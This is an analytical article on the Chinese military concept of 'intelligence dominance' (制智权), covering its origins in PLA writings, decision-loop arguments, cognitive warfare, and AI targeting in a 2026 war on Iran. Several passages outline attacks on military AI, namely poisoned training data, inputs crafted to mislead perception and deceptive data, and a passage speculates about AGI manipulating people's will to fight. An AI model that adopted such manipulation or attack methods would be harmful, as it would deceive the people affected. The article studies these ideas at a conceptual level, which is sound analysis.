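# Intelligence dominance (制智权): the Chinese military idea that superiority in AI decides wars

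## What intelligence dominance means and how the idea arose

Intelligence dominance is an English rendering of 制智权 (zhizhiquan), a term from the writings of officers in China's People's Liberation Army (PLA). It means control over thinking in war. The side that has it perceives, judges and decides better than its enemy, using machines for much of this, and can also confuse or disable the enemy's judgement. Officers who use the term place it in the same series as command of the sea and command of the air, and they expect it to decide wars in which artificial intelligence (AI) is central to fighting power. The earliest use found so far is from February 2019. The wider Chinese literature on what the PLA calls "intelligentized" warfare is some years older.

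### The term

Chinese military terms for this kind of superiority follow a fixed pattern. 制 means to control, 权 means power or authority, and the thing to be controlled goes between them. So 制海权 is command of the sea, 制空权 is command of the air (and the Chinese title of Giulio Douhet's classic book on air power), and 制信息权 is control of information, usually called "information dominance" in English. PLA writers freely coin new terms on this pattern. In September 2019, Xu Yan and Fu Wanjuan divided them in PLA Daily (解放军报), the armed forces' newspaper, into control of real spaces (land, sea, air and outer space) and control of virtual ones, such as information, the electromagnetic spectrum, computer networks and psychology. *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* (Iida, 2022), a survey of the debate by a researcher at Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, summarizes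 their article. The examples in that summary do not include control of intelligence, although the term was already in print.

The 智 in 制智权 is an old word for wisdom or wit. Modern Chinese uses it in 智能, the ability to think, and hence in 人工智能, artificial intelligence. The English is misleading because "intelligence" in a military text normally means what spies and satellites collect, which Chinese calls 情报. A commander who knows where the enemy's ships are has information, but still needs 智 to work out what they are about to do and to choose a response in time.

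Translators have not settled on a rendering of 制智权. Takagi, a Japanese army colonel, writes "intelligence dominance" in *New Tech, New Concepts* and sets it beside "control of the brain". Iida prefers "cognitive supremacy", though the Japanese original, *人民解放軍から見た人工知能の軍事に対するインパクト* (2020), keeps the Chinese term. The Chinese is itself ambiguous about whose thinking is at stake. Dong Jianmin wrote in *China National Defense Daily* in June 2019 that an attacker would eventually seize 制智权 by influencing how opponents think and by breaking into their command centre through its computers. *打造未来作战优势链路*, a PLA Daily article by Li Wei and Zhao Zipeng of 11 February 2020 on building superiority in future combat, focuses instead on advantages in data, computing power and algorithms. It calls 制智权 the "key support" of a faster cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. A definition has to include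 both human thinking and computing to cover both uses.

Li and Zhao's article also relates the term to the much more common phrase "intelligentized warfare" (智能化战争), which is the kind of war they expect. Intelligence dominance is the advantage each side tries to win in such a war, much as air superiority is an advantage within an air campaign. A third term, intelligentization (智能化), is the process of building AI into weapons, command, training and organisation. An army can pursue intelligentization for decades, and even fight an intelligentized war, without ever gaining intelligence dominance.

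### From information to intelligence

PLA theorists often divide military history into forms of war, each tied to a technology. Li Minghai of the PLA's National Defense University links these forms to how people produce things. In Iida's summary of the scheme, craftsmen's societies fought with swords and spears, and industry then brought mechanized warfare with tanks, aircraft and ships. The information industry brought informatized warfare (信息化战争), in which superior information is the main source of victory. Intelligentized warfare follows once AI takes over calculation from the human brain. Other authors count the stages differently. *共軍對智能化戰爭之認知與啟示* (Hsieh 2020), a Taiwanese study of PLA thinking, counts intelligentized war as the fifth generation because it gives firearms a separate stage before mechanized warfare.

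Intelligence dominance is meant to succeed information dominance, an earlier idea that Iida explains using the 2013 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*. This standard work by the PLA's Academy of Military Science treats war as made of materials, energy and information. Mechanized armies used materials and energy to destroy people and equipment. In an informatized war, good information would let the services fight together efficiently, and non-physical means such as cyberattacks could paralyse the enemy's chain of command. A force with information dominance can do both because it gathers, moves and uses information while denying the same to the enemy. The enemy then has no reliable way to direct its weapons, even if it still has most of them.

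By the mid-2010s the PLA had put information technology into its platforms and was gradually connecting its command and surveillance systems. It then had more data than it could use well, according to *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania 2017), a report by Elsa Kania of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. This problem probably best explains why some thought information dominance needed a successor. If both sides have plenty of sensors, the scarce thing is the ability to make sense of their data. In July 2019 Liu Haimin and Guo Qiucheng, whom Iida cites, wrote in PLA Daily that the struggle for control would shift in emphasis from information, sea and air to intelligence, space and networks.

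Intelligence dominance overlaps with earlier ideas about information networks, which were meant partly to speed up decisions. Takagi notes that in 1998 Arthur Cebrowski, the American theorist of "network-centric warfare", was already promising overwhelming victory through faster decisions. The Chinese writing adds the prospect that machines will do some of the judging and deciding themselves.

PLA authors disagree about how much AI will change warfare. Li Shijiang and colleagues at the National Defense University expect a revolution comparable to gunpowder or the steam engine. Ren Zehua and Jing Bing of the Army Infantry College call intelligentized warfare the highest form of informatized warfare. Li Dapeng of the Naval University of Engineering largely agrees, but adds that AI might yet bring a change on the scale of nuclear weapons if the technology develops far enough. Iida traces the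 disagreement to different forecasts about AI. Officers who expect machines to replace or surpass human intelligence fairly soon see a new form of war. Those who expect machines to remain assistants see an upgrade, in which intelligence dominance is information dominance with better software.

### Origins

Takagi credits the Chinese strategist Pang Hongliang with proposing intelligentized warfare as early as 2004, when only a handful of theorists were interested. Pang's January 2016 article in PLA Daily, on the dawn of an intelligentized military revolution, came at a better time and reached a different audience.

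Two events outside China increased the PLA's interest, one before Pang's 2016 article and one two months after it. In November 2014 the US Department of Defense announced its Third Offset strategy, an effort to renew America's military lead through AI, robotics and autonomous systems. PLA researchers followed it closely. According to Kania, the PLA had fallen behind in the previous revolution, in information technology, and feared both another "generational gap" and a "technological surprise attack" by an opponent with better tools. Then in March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by the Google company DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go. The following month the Academy of Military Science held a workshop on what the match meant for military command. Kania reports that the PLA held high-level seminars on AlphaGo, and that influential strategists took the result as proof that a machine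 could do the kind of analysis and planning war requires. It probably helped that Go is an old metaphor for strategy in China, although commanders rarely have the complete view of a conflict that Go players have of the board.

The Chinese debate began as a response to other countries. *中国の国防白書 2019 と智能化戦争* (Yatsuzuka, 2019), a commentary on China's 2019 defence white paper, describes China as following a trend set by the United States and Russia. Its evidence includes a PLA Daily article from December 2017 that pointed to an American robotics roadmap from 2013 and a Russian military robotics programme from 2014, and warned of an accelerating arms race.

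In 2017 this interest in military AI reached official policy. The government's national AI plan, issued in July, listed support for command decisions, war-gaming and simulation, and defence equipment among the intended uses of AI. In October Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's 19th Congress that China would speed up the development of military intelligentization. Yatsuzuka dates the sudden growth of the Chinese debate to that speech. The National Defense University's 2017 edition of *Science of Military Strategy* has a section on military competition in AI. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, head of the science and technology commission under the Central Military Commission, the body that commands the PLA, expressed the mood in a sentence that Kania quotes, "Whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted!"

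The vocabulary of dominance came a little later. In March 2018, Ren and Jing wrote of "intelligence superiority" (智能优势). The earliest use of 制智权 found for this report is in an article by Wang Peng in the February 2019 issue of the journal *国防科技* (National Defense Technology), for which the report relies on Yatsuzuka's account. Wang was deputy chief of staff in the army headquarters of the Eastern Theatre Command, which is opposite Taiwan. The article was mainly about training, but Wang also called the seizure of 制智权 the new strategic core of war, after command of the sea and of the air. In the same month, Dong Jianmin published a piece in *China National Defense Daily* whose title refers to a coming fight to seize control of intelligence and uses the variant 夺智权 (夺 means to seize). Because the two authors used nearly the same word within weeks of each other, it may already have been in circulation.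 An older example would not be surprising, since the word is easy to form on the pattern of the Chinese terms for command of the sea (制海权) and of the air (制空权).

Intelligentized warfare entered a state document in July 2019. China's 2015 defence white paper had described war as moving faster towards informatization. The 2019 edition, *China's National Defense in the New Era*, repeated this and added that "intelligentized warfare is on the horizon". The 2020 edition of the National Defense University's *Science of Military Strategy* discussed the subject in more depth and treated machine intelligence, working with humans, as a source of advantage in decision-making.

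The leadership's most recent statement came on 30 July 2026, when Xi led a Politburo study session on military modernization. According to *Xi Focus* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, he called for more military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and further work on the network information system, so as to "gradually establish an intelligent military system". This was one part of a session that also covered the PLA's goals for its centenary in 2027, combat training, Party control and corruption. Xi's call included both the older project of building networks and the newer one of adopting AI, and the word "gradually" suggests a slower change than a revolution.

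### How official is it?

The term 制智权 appears in none of these leadership statements. Xi's 2017 speech was about a process, the white paper's sentence was about a form of war, and the July 2026 remarks were about a set of technologies and a system. The documented early uses are all in signed articles. Wang's rank as a deputy chief of staff gives that article some weight, but it is still a proposal in a journal about training.

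Signed articles matter in the PLA. The Strategist's *China military watch*, a column from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, ranks the official military newspapers below the texts that tell the PLA how to fight, but says they help shape concepts and doctrine. *Science of Military Strategy* ranks higher because officers study from it, though academics wrote it and it is not an order. The leader's speeches, the white papers and the military strategic guideline rank above both. The guideline sets the basic direction for doctrine, organisation and training, but China does not publish it. Yatsuzuka noticed the phrase "military strategic guideline for the new era" appearing in PLA Daily from about January 2019, and suspected from this change of wording that the leadership had adopted a new guideline around then with intelligentized war in mind. As late as December 2024, *中國軍事智能化的發展與挑戰*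 (Chai and Hsieh, 2024), a study from Taiwan's defence research institute, treated a change in the official aim from winning informatized wars to winning intelligentized ones as something that might happen.

Takagi gives *Unrestricted Warfare* as an example of a book that foreign readers mistook for official Chinese strategy. Two Chinese air force colonels published it on their own account in 1999, but the English translation carried the subtitle *China's Master Plan to Destroy America*, and journalists and policymakers believed it. Takagi goes too far in arguing that intelligentized warfare is different because Xi has officially adopted the theory Pang had worked on for nearly two decades. The government adopted the name and a forecast that such warfare is on the horizon. Pang's book also describes tiny robots that slip into the rooms of presidents and commanders to threaten or drug them,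 and Takagi concedes that these methods are no official plan. The forecast does not commit the PLA to them, or to Wang's view of what the strategic core of war will be.

Kania did more than anyone to bring this literature to English readers. In June 2017 Kania published an article in The Strategy Bridge, with a Chinese title beginning *数字化* (digitalization), that described the path from informatized to intelligentized war. *Battlefield Singularity* followed in November and drew on far more Chinese sources. Its title refers to a predicted point at which combat becomes too fast for human minds. Kania found that the PLA had no formal strategy for AI at that time and no coherent set of theories accepted across the force. Conversations with PLA academics suggested that they knew the concept and that some had begun to teach it. The report's chapter on PLA strategic thinking describes the pursuit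 of superiority through AI but doesn't use the term 制智权. The nearest expression is "commanding heights" (制高点), which shares its first character.

By 2019 Kania also had a post at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In June of that year, Kania testified before the commission that advises the US Congress on China. Kania still warned that year that it was too early to speak of formal doctrine. A further study, published in the *Journal of Strategic Studies* in 2021, examined AI as part of what Chinese strategists regard as a revolution in military affairs.

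Other analysts have used much the same sources. *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (Pollpeter and Kerrigan, 2021), a study for the American research organisation CNA, reconstructs the concept from articles by Chinese writers, and Iida relied mainly on PLA Daily and similar publications. These sources give a good picture of what officers who write about AI believe, but those officers are probably keener on it than the rest. Iida's Japanese version cites the scholar Asano Ryo, who found enthusiastic theorists and reluctant practitioners on opposing sides of the Chinese debate. In 2020 Iida saw no sign that the PLA was organising units or fielding weapons on the assumption of an intelligentized war, and expected it to concentrate for the time being on the local, informatized wars already described in its official strategy.

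## How superiority in AI is supposed to win a war

The argument starts from the work of John Boyd, a US Air Force officer who described combat as a cycle in which each side observes, orients itself (works out what the observations mean), decides and acts. Every action changes the situation, so the cycle begins again. A side that completes this decision loop faster has more current information, while its opponent keeps responding to a situation that has already changed. PLA writers have adopted the loop, usually under its English initials, OODA, and ask what happens once machines carry out most of it. Their answer, pieced together from several articles, is that the side with better machines will get so far ahead that the other can no longer make a useful decision, even if it still has plenty of weapons.

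### From data to weapons

In their February 2020 article, Li Wei and Zhao Zipeng describe a chain of four advantages, in data, computing power, algorithms and weapons control, each of which leads to the next. They don't work through an example, but a hypothetical one could begin with a warship leaving port at night with its radar and radios off.

Li and Zhao write that informatized war had people in the loop, whereas intelligentized war has data in the loop, and that the opening contest is over who controls the data. The data includes everything the sensors pick up, from satellite images and drone footage to underwater detection and electronic signals. Machines then clean the data, search it and pick out patterns, work that now takes a lot of staff, while people only assist. The result is a continuous record of the whole battlespace on a common grid of place and time. The claimed advantage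 is coverage, because even a silent ship has to show up somewhere in the data.

Zhao Guolin, Liang Nianfeng and Zhou Guangtao give a more specific example in an article on the same newspaper page. They suggest recording the ordinary radio, television and satellite signals over an area in peacetime. In a crisis, software would compare the current signals with that baseline and look for anomalies that could reveal a silent or stealthy approach.

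The second link, computing power, turns this record into an understanding of the situation. Li and Zhao want cloud systems, backed by supercomputers, to work out that a blurred image, an underwater contact and an intercepted conversation all concern one ship, identify it and forecast where it will be. They claim this would make the understanding more accurate and more timely. In Boyd's terms this is orientation, the step where a human staff with too much data is most likely to get stuck.

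Algorithms then combine the forecast with what is known about each side's forces and the performance of their weapons, and propose a course of action, such as which unit should intercept the ship and when. Li and Zhao expect the algorithms to find connections that a planner could never reach by reasoning, and want them to train in simulated contests until they grow from "childish" to mature. The claimed advantage is that commanders get a better plan sooner. This is the boldest step in the argument. A program can fight millions of simulated battles, but it would learn only about the simulated enemy, and Li and Zhao don't explain how it would learn about the real one. They call these programs decision aids, so a commander would presumably still approve the plan.

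The last link, weapons control, turns the plan into a strike. Data centres and supercomputers connect to the command network and the weapons, and load routes and attack plans before launch or in real time. Close to the target, the weapon compares images taken at several wavelengths with the target's expected features and corrects its aim. A damage assessment follows and can start the next round.

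Li and Zhao don't define 制智权 separately from these advantages. They seem to mean that a side has it when its lead in data, computing power and algorithms is large enough to control the loop. They want the enemy to keep repeating the first two steps, observing and orienting, forever. They call this 死循环, literally "dead loop", the Chinese programming term for an infinite loop.

They don't explain the mechanism, but invented numbers can illustrate it. Suppose the enemy needs six minutes to observe and orient, and ten to complete the whole loop. If its opponent acts every eight minutes, the enemy still has time to reach a decision. If its opponent acts every five, the situation changes before the enemy has made sense of it, and the enemy has to start again. A modest lead in speed is therefore not enough to keep the enemy from deciding. One side's whole loop has to be shorter than the time the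 other needs to observe and orient, and each action has to change something that matters to the enemy's decision. Even then, the enemy can act on a rough picture, as commanders have always done.

### The claim about speed

In *警惕智能化作战新挑战*, a PLA Daily article of 18 May 2021 about the new challenges of intelligentized operations, Li Shihua, Zhang Zhichang and Cao Xinhu (2021) write that the loop took about three days in the Gulf War of 1991, about three hours in Kosovo in 1999, 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001 and ten minutes in Iraq in 2003. In the 2020 fighting over Nagorno-Karabakh, they write, drones found and struck targets in nearly real time. They conclude that war is entering an age of the "instant kill", in which a commander who relies on experience alone will be too slow.

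These figures are the paper's own, and it cites no source for them. It presents them as the length of the OODA cycle, but doesn't specify whose cycle it was or which events marked its start and end. The figures also seem to measure different things. Three days sounds like the time it takes to plan a set of air strikes, while "nearly real time" describes the interval between a drone spotting a vehicle and hitting it. A drone crew can do that in seconds while the headquarters above it still takes days to decide where to send its brigades.

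It is still plausible that the loop has been getting shorter. But by these figures, it had already shrunk by a factor of more than 400 between 1991 and 2003, before modern machine learning played any part. Networks, precision weapons and better surveillance are more likely causes. This shortening is good evidence for the older idea of information dominance, but it supports intelligence dominance only if human thought is now the slowest remaining part of the loop, as PLA theorists believe.

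Chen Hanghui took this belief to its conclusion with the battlefield singularity, the predicted point at which combat becomes too fast for human minds and commanders have to hand many of their decisions to machines. The term gave Kania's 2017 report its title. Americans use the idea too. CNAS's *Paul Scharre on How AI Could Transform the Nature of War* (2025) describes it as a "tipping point" at which AI increasingly replaces people in much of the military. In the Chinese argument, AI helps commanders decide until that point, after which those who insist on deciding for themselves slow down their own side, and the advantage goes to whichever army is more willing to trust its software.

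If both sides hand decisions to machines, speed may no longer give either an advantage. In Li Minghai's "algorithm game" (算法博弈), two first-rate armies both have capable machines, and the one with the better algorithms gains the operational advantage. 博弈 is also the word for "game" in game theory, where a player's best move depends on what the other player will do. Li put the term forward in two articles in early 2019, but CCAS's *CHINA-PLA*, a short Indian summary of the foreign analysis, traces it to 2017. It mentions the academic An Bo, who proposed using algorithmic game theory to allocate resources for tasks such as guarding infrastructure and patrolling borders. Li applied the idea to war between major powers rather than policing.

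In one of those articles, according to The Washington Times (2019), Li called AI a key "war-winning mechanism". Jamestown Foundation's *A Smarter Battlefield?* adds that he expected heavy use of unmanned systems to greatly shorten the decision loop. In *The “Algorithm Game” and Its Implications for Chinese War Control*, Wang and Dotson (2019) infer from two articles by one officer that the concept may be the start of a doctrine joining AI to game theory, and that it is connected with the PLA's wish to control how a conflict escalates.

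Sources disagree about where Li works. Kania named a different institution in her 2019 testimony, but Wang and Dotson describe him as a senior colonel who teaches at the National Defense University. Yatsuzuka (2019) also lists him as an associate professor there in *China's 2019 National Defense White Paper and Intelligent Warfare*.

### Denying the enemy its machines

Command of the air means using the sky and keeping the enemy out of it. Intelligence dominance likewise includes keeping the enemy from using AI. Li Dapeng, one of the officers Iida discusses, lists the enemy's AI, network and data as targets.

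These attacks would have different effects. False data would leave the algorithms running but make them reason from a false picture of the battlefield. A network failure would stop good decisions from reaching the weapons. An attack on the AI itself would make it misread accurate sensor data. Sheng Fei, Liang Haimin and Song Zhifeng (2026), in *把握作战体系智能化演进特征*, list much the same three dangers to an intelligentized force: poisoned data that contaminates its models, cyberattacks that paralyse its command links, and inputs designed to mislead its perception. They warn that one failed node could spread its error through the automated decisions of the others until the whole system collapses. Li Shihua and colleagues also expect the use of AI on the battlefield to prompt countermeasures, including deceptive data and algorithms that counter other algorithms.

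Denial may be more attractive than outright superiority because the attacker doesn't need the best AI. Interfering with the other side's AI enough to make it unreliable could be enough. A corrupted system can also do more harm than one that has stopped working, because the commander may not realize that anything is wrong.

The simplest way to deny an enemy data is to hide, as Lu Feng and Liu Zhichao argued on the same page of PLA Daily as the figures on speed. They advise forces to gather quickly, strike, and scatter again before the enemy completes one OODA loop. Their example is the Yugoslav army, which by their account kept more than 80 per cent of its strength through 78 days of NATO bombing in the Kosovo war by hiding its equipment in mountains and forests. NATO's loop had supposedly just fallen from three days to three hours, but the extra speed was of limited use against tanks NATO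 couldn't find.

Two PLA authors, Shen Shoulin and Zhang Guoning, describe the attack more broadly, as "cognitive confrontation", which would replace the older emphasis on controlling land, sea and air. CENJOWS (2019), an Indian military think tank, quotes them as saying that success in this confrontation comes from "damaging or interfering with the cognition of the enemy". The enemy's cognition could be that of its computers, its commanders or both.

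### Superior machines or control of minds

Takagi believes the core of intelligentized warfare is using AI to control the will of an enemy's presidents, legislators, senior commanders and citizens. He considers better targeting and faster planning secondary, because a leader who has lost the will to fight won't use whatever weapons remain.

The method he describes also targets the public. Since using tiny robots to threaten or drug leaders might enrage citizens, false news and other manipulation would discredit the government and prepare people to accept its change of policy. This takes detailed knowledge of individuals, and Takagi points to the mass of personal data China has already collected, including confidential records on 21.5 million people from the US government's personnel office. He also argues that a way to win without invading Taiwan would appeal to Beijing, because an invasion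 would be difficult and could bring in the United States.

Takagi credits Pang Hongliang's book with the specific methods, including the robots, but not with the phrase "control of the brain". He sets that phrase beside intelligence dominance and introduces it as part of what "Chinese thinkers" in general believe, and he adds that Pang is not the only one to describe such concepts. The origin of the phrase is therefore unclear from Takagi's account.

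The two readings imply different kinds of victory. If intelligence dominance means superior machines, a country wins by acting faster than the enemy's air defences can react, and this could be tested in an exercise. If it means control of minds, victory is persuading an enemy government to give up or its ally to stay out of the war, perhaps before any battle. A country could easily achieve one without the other. For example, its missiles might hit every target while the bombardment makes the people it hopes to persuade more determined to resist.

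Both readings have support in the Chinese texts. Li and Zhao, who use the term 制智权 itself, write about sensors, computers and weapons and never mention the will of leaders or citizens. But Takagi is right that Chinese definitions of intelligentized warfare often put a cognitive domain beside land, sea, air, space and cyberspace, and that the Pentagon's 2021 report on the PLA left it out. Iida also finds PLA authors extending the battlefield to the cognition of national leaders and commanders. Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, finds that the 2020 *Science of Military Strategy* treats cognitive operations as one of the essentials. Takagi overreaches in making control of the will *the* core of the concept, since only some officers see it that way and others are mostly interested in better targeting.

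The idea of attacking the enemy's mind is also much older in China than AI. A short piece by Kuang Dong, on the same page of PLA Daily as Li and Zhao's article, opens with the ancient maxim that attacking hearts is better than attacking cities. Kuang wants psychological attacks to unsettle enemy commanders, break their troops' morale and frighten the public, and doesn't mention AI. The 2021 article on speed combines this tradition with AI. Li Shihua and colleagues divide cognitive confrontation among physical space, virtual space and the human mind, and expect people and machines to fight in every combination, including machine against machine. They think victory will depend less on destroying forces and more on morale, public feeling and disrupting command.

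Language models are a more believable tool for this half of the argument than Pang's robots. In *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng (2025) consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI on a par with human intelligence. Both are at the National Defense University, and Hu was chief designer of the PLA's first large computer wargaming system. They expect AGI to react far faster than people, perhaps leaving a weaker opponent no chance to act. They also fear that a system could form intimate relationships with people through language and change their beliefs, until someone malicious controls their will to fight. They ask whether a side could change that will without bloodshed, and whether force would then still belong in the definition of war. They answer cautiously that war may take new forms but will still compel an enemy to submit.

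### The argument in 2026

The most senior recent proponent of this argument is Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University. Bloomberg reported in August 2026 on Zhu's article in *China Military Science*, a leading defence journal, and *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах* (Sizov, 2026) retells the story in Ukrainian. Zhu's steps are close to those of Li and Zhao six years earlier. Zhu says the PLA should gather huge amounts of combat data, analyse it to show the situation in real time, use algorithms to produce the best plans and use AI to automate decisions as events unfold. Zhu combines this with cognitive warfare, which Zhu treats as the basis of advanced combat power, and wants the PLA to outpace its opponents in awareness, command decisions and psychological warfare. Sizov doesn't give Zhu's Chinese wording,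 so it is unclear whether 制智权 appears in the original.

Sheng and colleagues argued in PLA Daily on 12 November that no advantage fixed before a war will last, because both sides' systems will keep learning during it, a point Li and Zhao did not make. In their account, the side that updates its data and algorithms faster pulls further ahead the longer the fighting goes on. An army could therefore start with the better AI and lose its lead to one that retrains faster.

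To deal with the problem of speed, they also propose that commanders set the rules of engagement and the limits of authority in advance, and that large numbers of "micro decision centres" then act within them without waiting for orders. People stay in charge in the sense that they wrote the rules, but they make many of their decisions before anyone has seen the situation those decisions apply to. Sheng and colleagues expect people to move from approving each step to supervising, and think people may eventually leave the loop altogether, but still want humans to keep final control.

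Other PLA Daily authors are more conservative. In *把握好智能化联合作战筹划中的辩证关系*, a 20 October article on planning joint operations, Yang Lan (2026) insists that machine intelligence is always a tool. People set the direction, machines run the projections and people make the decision. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, treats this as a long-standing promise that the newspaper "may no longer be able to keep". Yang's position is hard to reconcile with Zhu's automated decisions. If commanders approve every important change of plan, as in Yang's scheme, the loop can't run much faster than they can think.

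Organisation gets more attention than it did in 2020. *军规先于算法* (2026), a PLA Daily article published online on 1 October, warns that a technical lead doesn't turn into fighting ability by itself, and that muskets, tanks and nuclear weapons changed war through organisation, tactics and command. On 25 November, Zhang Xicheng (2026), in *在智能化赛道上奋勇争先*, called data a "new type of ammunition" and algorithms the "key to victory". But Zhang complained that some units use intelligent equipment with the habits of mechanized war, and that a clever device without data or trained people is only an ornament.

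Neither Zhang nor Sheng and colleagues use 制智权. Both articles use the ordinary military phrase "initiative on the battlefield" (战场主动权), and Sheng and colleagues also use "commanding heights" and the slogan 以智克智, "overcome intelligence with intelligence". Two articles can't show that officers have given up the term, but PLA Daily evidently still publishes arguments for superiority in AI that don't use it.

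## Would superiority in AI decide a war?

The officers who expect AI to decide wars make three claims: combat will become too fast for people to follow, the side with better machines will then make better and faster decisions, and this lead will give it control of the air, the sea and every other domain. Some of these claims could be true without the others. Machines could take over most decisions in combat without giving either side much of an edge, and an army could make better decisions than its enemy and still run out of missiles.

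Puranen and Kukkola (2025) compared Chinese and Russian military writing from 2014 to 2024 in *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?* They found that the Chinese writers treat good information as necessary but no longer sufficient. In these writers' view, an army must also act on that information faster than its enemy while interfering with the enemy's thinking.

### Can people keep up?

The best evidence that machines outpace people comes from air combat. In 2020 an AI system beat a skilled US Air Force pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights organised by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Two civilian academics in Beijing, Jia Zifang and Wang Dong (2020), cite this result in *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义*, an article on how AI affects the form of war. They argue that a modern fighter's radar and data links already build a picture of the battle faster than its pilot can use it, which makes the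 pilot the slowest part of the decision loop.

Much of a war is slow for other reasons, though. At 15 knots, a landing fleet takes more than six hours to cross 180 kilometres of water, however fast its planners work. Defenders of the theory can answer that planning used to be slow too. Maven, the US military's main targeting software, cuts strike planning from hours or days to minutes, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. The claim about speed therefore holds for work in headquarters as well as in cockpits, but not for sailing, resupply or a government's decision to go to war.

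Some PLA authors find the speed of AI warfare alarming. In *管控好智能化风险*, a PLA Daily article of 7 May 2020 on managing the risks of AI, Xu Zhidong and Yang Lei (2020) imagine an automated system that picks out targets from missile silos to aircraft carriers as soon as a war begins. An opponent would have so little time to respond that it would be tempted to strike first. Xu and Yang also fear that humans will lose their supervisory role, that cheap unmanned weapons will make governments readier to fight, and that terrorists will get hold of the software.

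Xu and Yang think armies will adopt unreliable systems anyway, because no great power dares to fall behind. They call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each army does better by adopting the systems whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had. This explains well why armies might hand decisions to machines, but it is no reason to think that either would gain a decisive lead by doing so.

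### Do better machines make better decisions?

PLA authors also have many doubts about whether superiority in AI would decide a war. In *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, Takagi (2025) reviewed all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that PLA Daily published in 2023. He found that 132 discussed intelligentization, and identified four areas in which the authors expected AI to matter.

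| Area | Articles |
|---|---|
| Military decision-making | 40 |
| Unmanned weapons | 27 |
| Cognitive operations | 14 |
| Awareness of the battlefield | 10 |

The counts measure interest rather than agreement. Some authors expect AI to start by advising commanders, for instance by finding similar past battles. They expect it to write whole operational plans next, and finally to dominate decisions throughout the fighting. Others think current AI can only assist, and that people will remain the decisive factor.

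Many of the risks they admit concern data. Machine learning often depends on labelled examples, but reconnaissance images and intercepted messages arrive without labels. The enemy mixes false signals with real ones, and the two are hard to tell apart. A language model may give random answers on military subjects missing from its training data. They also worry that weapons could escape control, and that operations could move too fast for political leaders to stop a crisis from escalating.

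Better data wouldn't solve all of this. On the same page of PLA Daily as the article on risks, Hu Jianwen and Wang Keqiang explain why war games predict results badly. Some games use wrong data or models, which their designers can fix. But the possible outcomes of a complex battle also vary so widely that even the average of many runs may be far from the actual result. Better data and models can't remove that error, so Hu and Wang want commanders to use simulations to understand a problem rather than to forecast its result. This is a problem for Li Wei and Zhao Zipeng's claim that algorithms will mature in simulated contests and find plans that no human could. Liu Shucai similarly argued in 2018 that AI changes the fog of war without removing it.

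The enemy will also try to add to the uncertainty. *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles*, an Australian defence paper from 2021, sums up AI's usefulness in war as "find and fool". AI is excellent at picking out objects against a cluttered background, but opponents can deceive it. A Ukrainian drone specialist told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. The newspaper also cites Pentagon figures, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad conditions, Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent. Those figures are old for this field, and current software is probably much better.

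According to Takagi, the more optimistic PLA writers answer such objections by arguing that enough data and a large enough model can produce abilities that nobody designed, and they took ChatGPT as evidence. They point to AlphaZero, which beat AlphaGo without learning from human games, and expect AI to find weaknesses in an enemy that people would miss. They also compare the present objections to military AI with the horse manure that once covered London's streets. Nobody solved that problem, but it disappeared when cars replaced horses, and they think the objections may disappear in the same way.

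The bet on larger models has done well since 2023, and some of the complaints about ChatGPT are already out of date. Deception is a more lasting problem because AI can help one army design better decoys even as it helps the other spot them. AlphaZero also had the complete rules of the games it played, which no army has for its next war.

Takagi says the PLA knows it might be overestimating AI. He warns that theories of victory through one new technology have often failed, such as Giulio Douhet's theory in the 1920s that bombing alone could break an enemy's will. But he also thinks an army that designs a new kind of war could surprise the United States, as Germany did when it defeated France in 1940. He leaves open whether AI will make this possible.

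The German example doesn't help the case for intelligence dominance much. By Takagi's own account, the French had more and better tanks than the Germans. The Germans won because they had worked out a better way to use theirs. If AI follows that pattern, an army with worse algorithms could win by using them better.

### The war on Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Maven, which runs on software from the American company Palantir, helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, and the total reached 13,000 within a month (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, Newsweek). The system combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, it then identified the unit best placed to hit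 each target and proposed how to attack and with what munitions. Li and Zhao had described much the same sequence in 2020. Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander in the region, said that AI helped leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react".

One of the first day's targets was a girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor reports that 156 civilians died, 120 of them children, while Iranian state media put the death toll at 182. The school was next to, or perhaps inside, an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps compound. Satellite images described by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) show that separate entrances appeared there between mid-2015 and early 2016, so the Americans may have used a description that was about ten years out of date.

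US officials had chances to catch the mistake. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that an analyst had left a note that the site was a school. Three sources told CNN that, for the sake of "expediency", officials ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, even though the targeting platform displayed alerts, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike* (2026).

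Who or what was to blame is still disputed. Press reports citing US officials mention outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) reports that a Pentagon review also cites cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm. Semafor's sources blamed people rather than AI, and Palantir maintains that nothing shows its software was at fault. By late November the Pentagon had not published its findings.

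In each of these accounts, the military had old data and didn't check it. Maven's speed didn't help, and it probably made checking harder, since officers had more targets to review and less time for each. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told Newsweek that AI can speed up existing errors if it simply copies what militaries already do. A high rate of strikes can therefore be a sign of either good decisions or poor checking.

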